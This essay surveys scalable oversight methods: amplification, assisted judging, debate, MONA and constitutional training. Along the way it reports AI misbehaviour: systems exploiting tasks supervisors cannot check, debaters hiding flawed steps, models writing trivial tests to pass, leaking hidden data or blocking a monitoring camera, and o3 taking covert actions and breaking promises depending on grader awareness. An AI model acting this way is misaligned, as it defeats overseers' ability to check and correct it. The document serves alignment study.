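Suppose 20% of a model's answers have a confident tone. These are right 60% of the time and the others 50%, but only because the model tends to sound confident on easier questions. If each right answer gets a reward of 1, regardless of tone, the average reward is 0.52 and the covariance between confident tone and reward is 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.016. One round of selection adds 0.016/0.52, or about 3 percentage points, to the share of confident answers. If the success rates stay the same, the share passes 60% after ten rounds.

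In the paper's simulation, a trait that didn't affect the reward became more common when it correlated positively with the quality of an action, and less common when it correlated negatively. It couldn't spread if no action displayed it. Training on judgments can therefore pass on unintended traits, as subliminal learning does with demonstrations. But subliminal learning requires a matching demonstrator and student, while a correlation with reward can arise in any model.

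### Demonstrations by a person with AI help

Amplification tries to raise the limit on what a model can learn by imitation by improving the demonstrator. A person splits a question that is too hard for them into easier ones, has the current model answer those, and combines the answers. The model then learns to copy the combined answer, so it can help the person with harder questions in the next round.

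For example, suppose a diagram has an arrow from each point to another point, and the question is where someone ends up after following 64 arrows. At first the model can follow only one arrow. The person asks the model where one arrow leads, then asks again from the new point, which gives a demonstration for two arrows. After the model learns to follow two, the person can demonstrate four in the same way. Six rounds of doubling reach 64, and the person never has to do more than combine two answers.

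Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested amplification in 2018 on five toy problems, including one much like this. A simple program took the person's place. The model learned to answer the hard questions without seeing correct answers to them, and it learned only modestly more slowly than it would have from correct answers.

But small errors can build up. If the model gets a single arrow wrong 0.1% of the time and errors never cancel, the answer for 64 arrows is wrong about 6% of the time. It is also unclear how much real work can be divided so neatly. An experienced doctor may recognize an illness without being able to list the smaller questions that led to the diagnosis.

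Amplification also weakens the safety argument for imitation. After many rounds, the model is copying what a person would do with a large number of AI assistants, and nobody has watched such a group long enough to know how it behaves. The combined effect of the model's steps may be unlike anything a person has done, even if each step is close to something a person did.

### Judgments by a person with AI help

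An assistant can help a judge by pointing out flaws. Leike describes an experiment in which people looked for flaws in summaries, with or without critiques written by a model. OpenAI, which published the study in 2022, reported that people found about 50% more flaws with the critiques.

This kind of help is difficult to test on tasks that people can't judge alone, because nobody knows the right verdict. Leike describes another researcher's solution, which is to take a real answer and add a subtle flaw. Researchers then show some judges the original and others the flawed version, with or without an assistant, and see who finds the flaw. Judges never see the two versions side by side, because that would make the task too easy. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that an assistant might learn to recognize altered text without understanding what is wrong with it.

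In 2024, OpenAI used inserted bugs in this way to train CriticGPT, a model that reviews code. Reviewers preferred its critiques to those written by paid humans 63% of the time on mistakes that had occurred naturally in a model's code. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and did so more often alone than when working with a person.

Leike wants to extend this method in levels. Level 1 contains tasks that people can judge alone. Level 2 contains tasks they can judge with help from an assistant trained only on level 1 tasks, and so on. Writing a large program might be a level 2 task if finding a bug in it is a level 1 task. But if demonstrating the bug takes a complicated test, the judge may need a second assistant to check the test.

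A system that knew more about the levels than its supervisors did could exploit this arrangement. It might recognize that a task was too hard for anyone to check at the current stage of training, and act without constraint on that task. Leike says that knowing when to trust an assistant is a core open problem, but he thinks level 2 alone might help a lot.

### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge decides which one won. Suppose one system defends its answer with a proof of 1,024 steps. The other claims that there is a mistake in the second half, then narrows it to the first half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds, they disagree about a single step, and the judge has to check only that step.

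In theory, a judge who can check only short proofs can directly verify answers to problems in NP, and with ideal debaters the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and is believed to be much larger than NP. In an early experiment, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59% of digits when the pixels were random and 89% when two debaters chose them.

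Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate with language models in 2024. The debaters could read a story, while the judges had to answer questions about it without the full text. Human judges answered correctly 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

In these tests, the judges lacked information that the debaters could quote from the story, which is a different problem from judging a system with greater skill. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate clearly improved on unaided judging when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, but results were mixed on tasks such as math and logic, where everyone had the same information.

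A dishonest debater can also make an argument so complicated that neither side can find the faulty step, even if the honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong. Repeatedly splitting the argument in half to locate the error fails too, because each half looks plausible. Researchers have proposed debate rules that avoid this problem, but only under assumptions that exclude arguments whose conclusion depends on very small differences in the probability of each step.

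### Approving one step at a time

Some exploits need several steps, with the early ones preparing for a reward later. *MONA* (2025), by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, removes the incentive to prepare. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Standard reinforcement learning strengthens an action if it leads to more reward later, while MONA trains each action only on

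immediate reward + the overseer's approval of that action.

The overseer approves of actions that seem likely to lead to good results, but what happens later doesn't change the reward an action gets.

In one experiment, a model wrote unit tests and then a program, and the program earned a reward for passing those tests. Suppose the scores for the first step are as follows:

| First step | Overseer's approval | Reward for the program later |
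|---|---|---|
| Write thorough tests | 8 | 6 |
| Write trivial tests | 2 | 10 |

Standard reinforcement learning on the later reward favors trivial tests, because any program passes them, while MONA favors thorough ones. Farquhar and colleagues also tried a loan application task, where a model could pass on hidden information about an applicant, and a grid world, where an agent could block the camera that monitored it. In all three settings, models learned the multi-step exploit under standard training and avoided it under MONA.

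MONA implements much of Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents, and it depends on the overseer in the same way. It doesn't prevent an exploit that takes a single step, such as one persuasive but false answer. It can also miss good plans. An overseer rating AlphaZero's moves one at a time might have rejected a sacrifice that wins the game 20 moves later. A system trained this way can do things nobody could demonstrate, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer beforehand.

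### Explaining what is wanted

People usually teach each other with explanations as well as examples and grades. An explanation can cover situations that no demonstrator or judge has encountered, which is useful if a system is more capable than its supervisors.

Anthropic has trained its Claude models with a written constitution since 2023. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes the constitution as an input to training, because developers sample principles from it when they generate the training data. A model can use a principle to revise its own answer, which produces a demonstration, or to choose between two answers, which produces a judgment. The written explanation therefore reaches the final model partly through demonstrations and judgments, and faults in either can distort it.

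The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 mostly gives reasons instead of standalone principles, but keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. For example, it asks Claude to put a high priority on not undermining appropriate human oversight, and explains that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without knowing it. Examples could show Claude accepting correction in a hundred situations, but the explanation is meant to help in situations unlike any of those.

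The clearest way to test this would be to train one model on reasons and another on an equal amount of examples, then compare them in situations that neither set covers. Available results are less direct. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to reason about written principles against deception, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The training also included example answers that applied the principles, so the reasons may not explain the whole drop. Højmark and colleagues note that this training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

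Their own experiment provides separate evidence that descriptions can change behavior without examples. The invented documents only described what people and graders preferred, yet they changed how often the late version of o3 broke its promise from 87% to 9%. However, the documents used to train the model in the 87% condition also described OpenAI's leaders as preferring honesty, and it still usually did what it believed the grader would reward.
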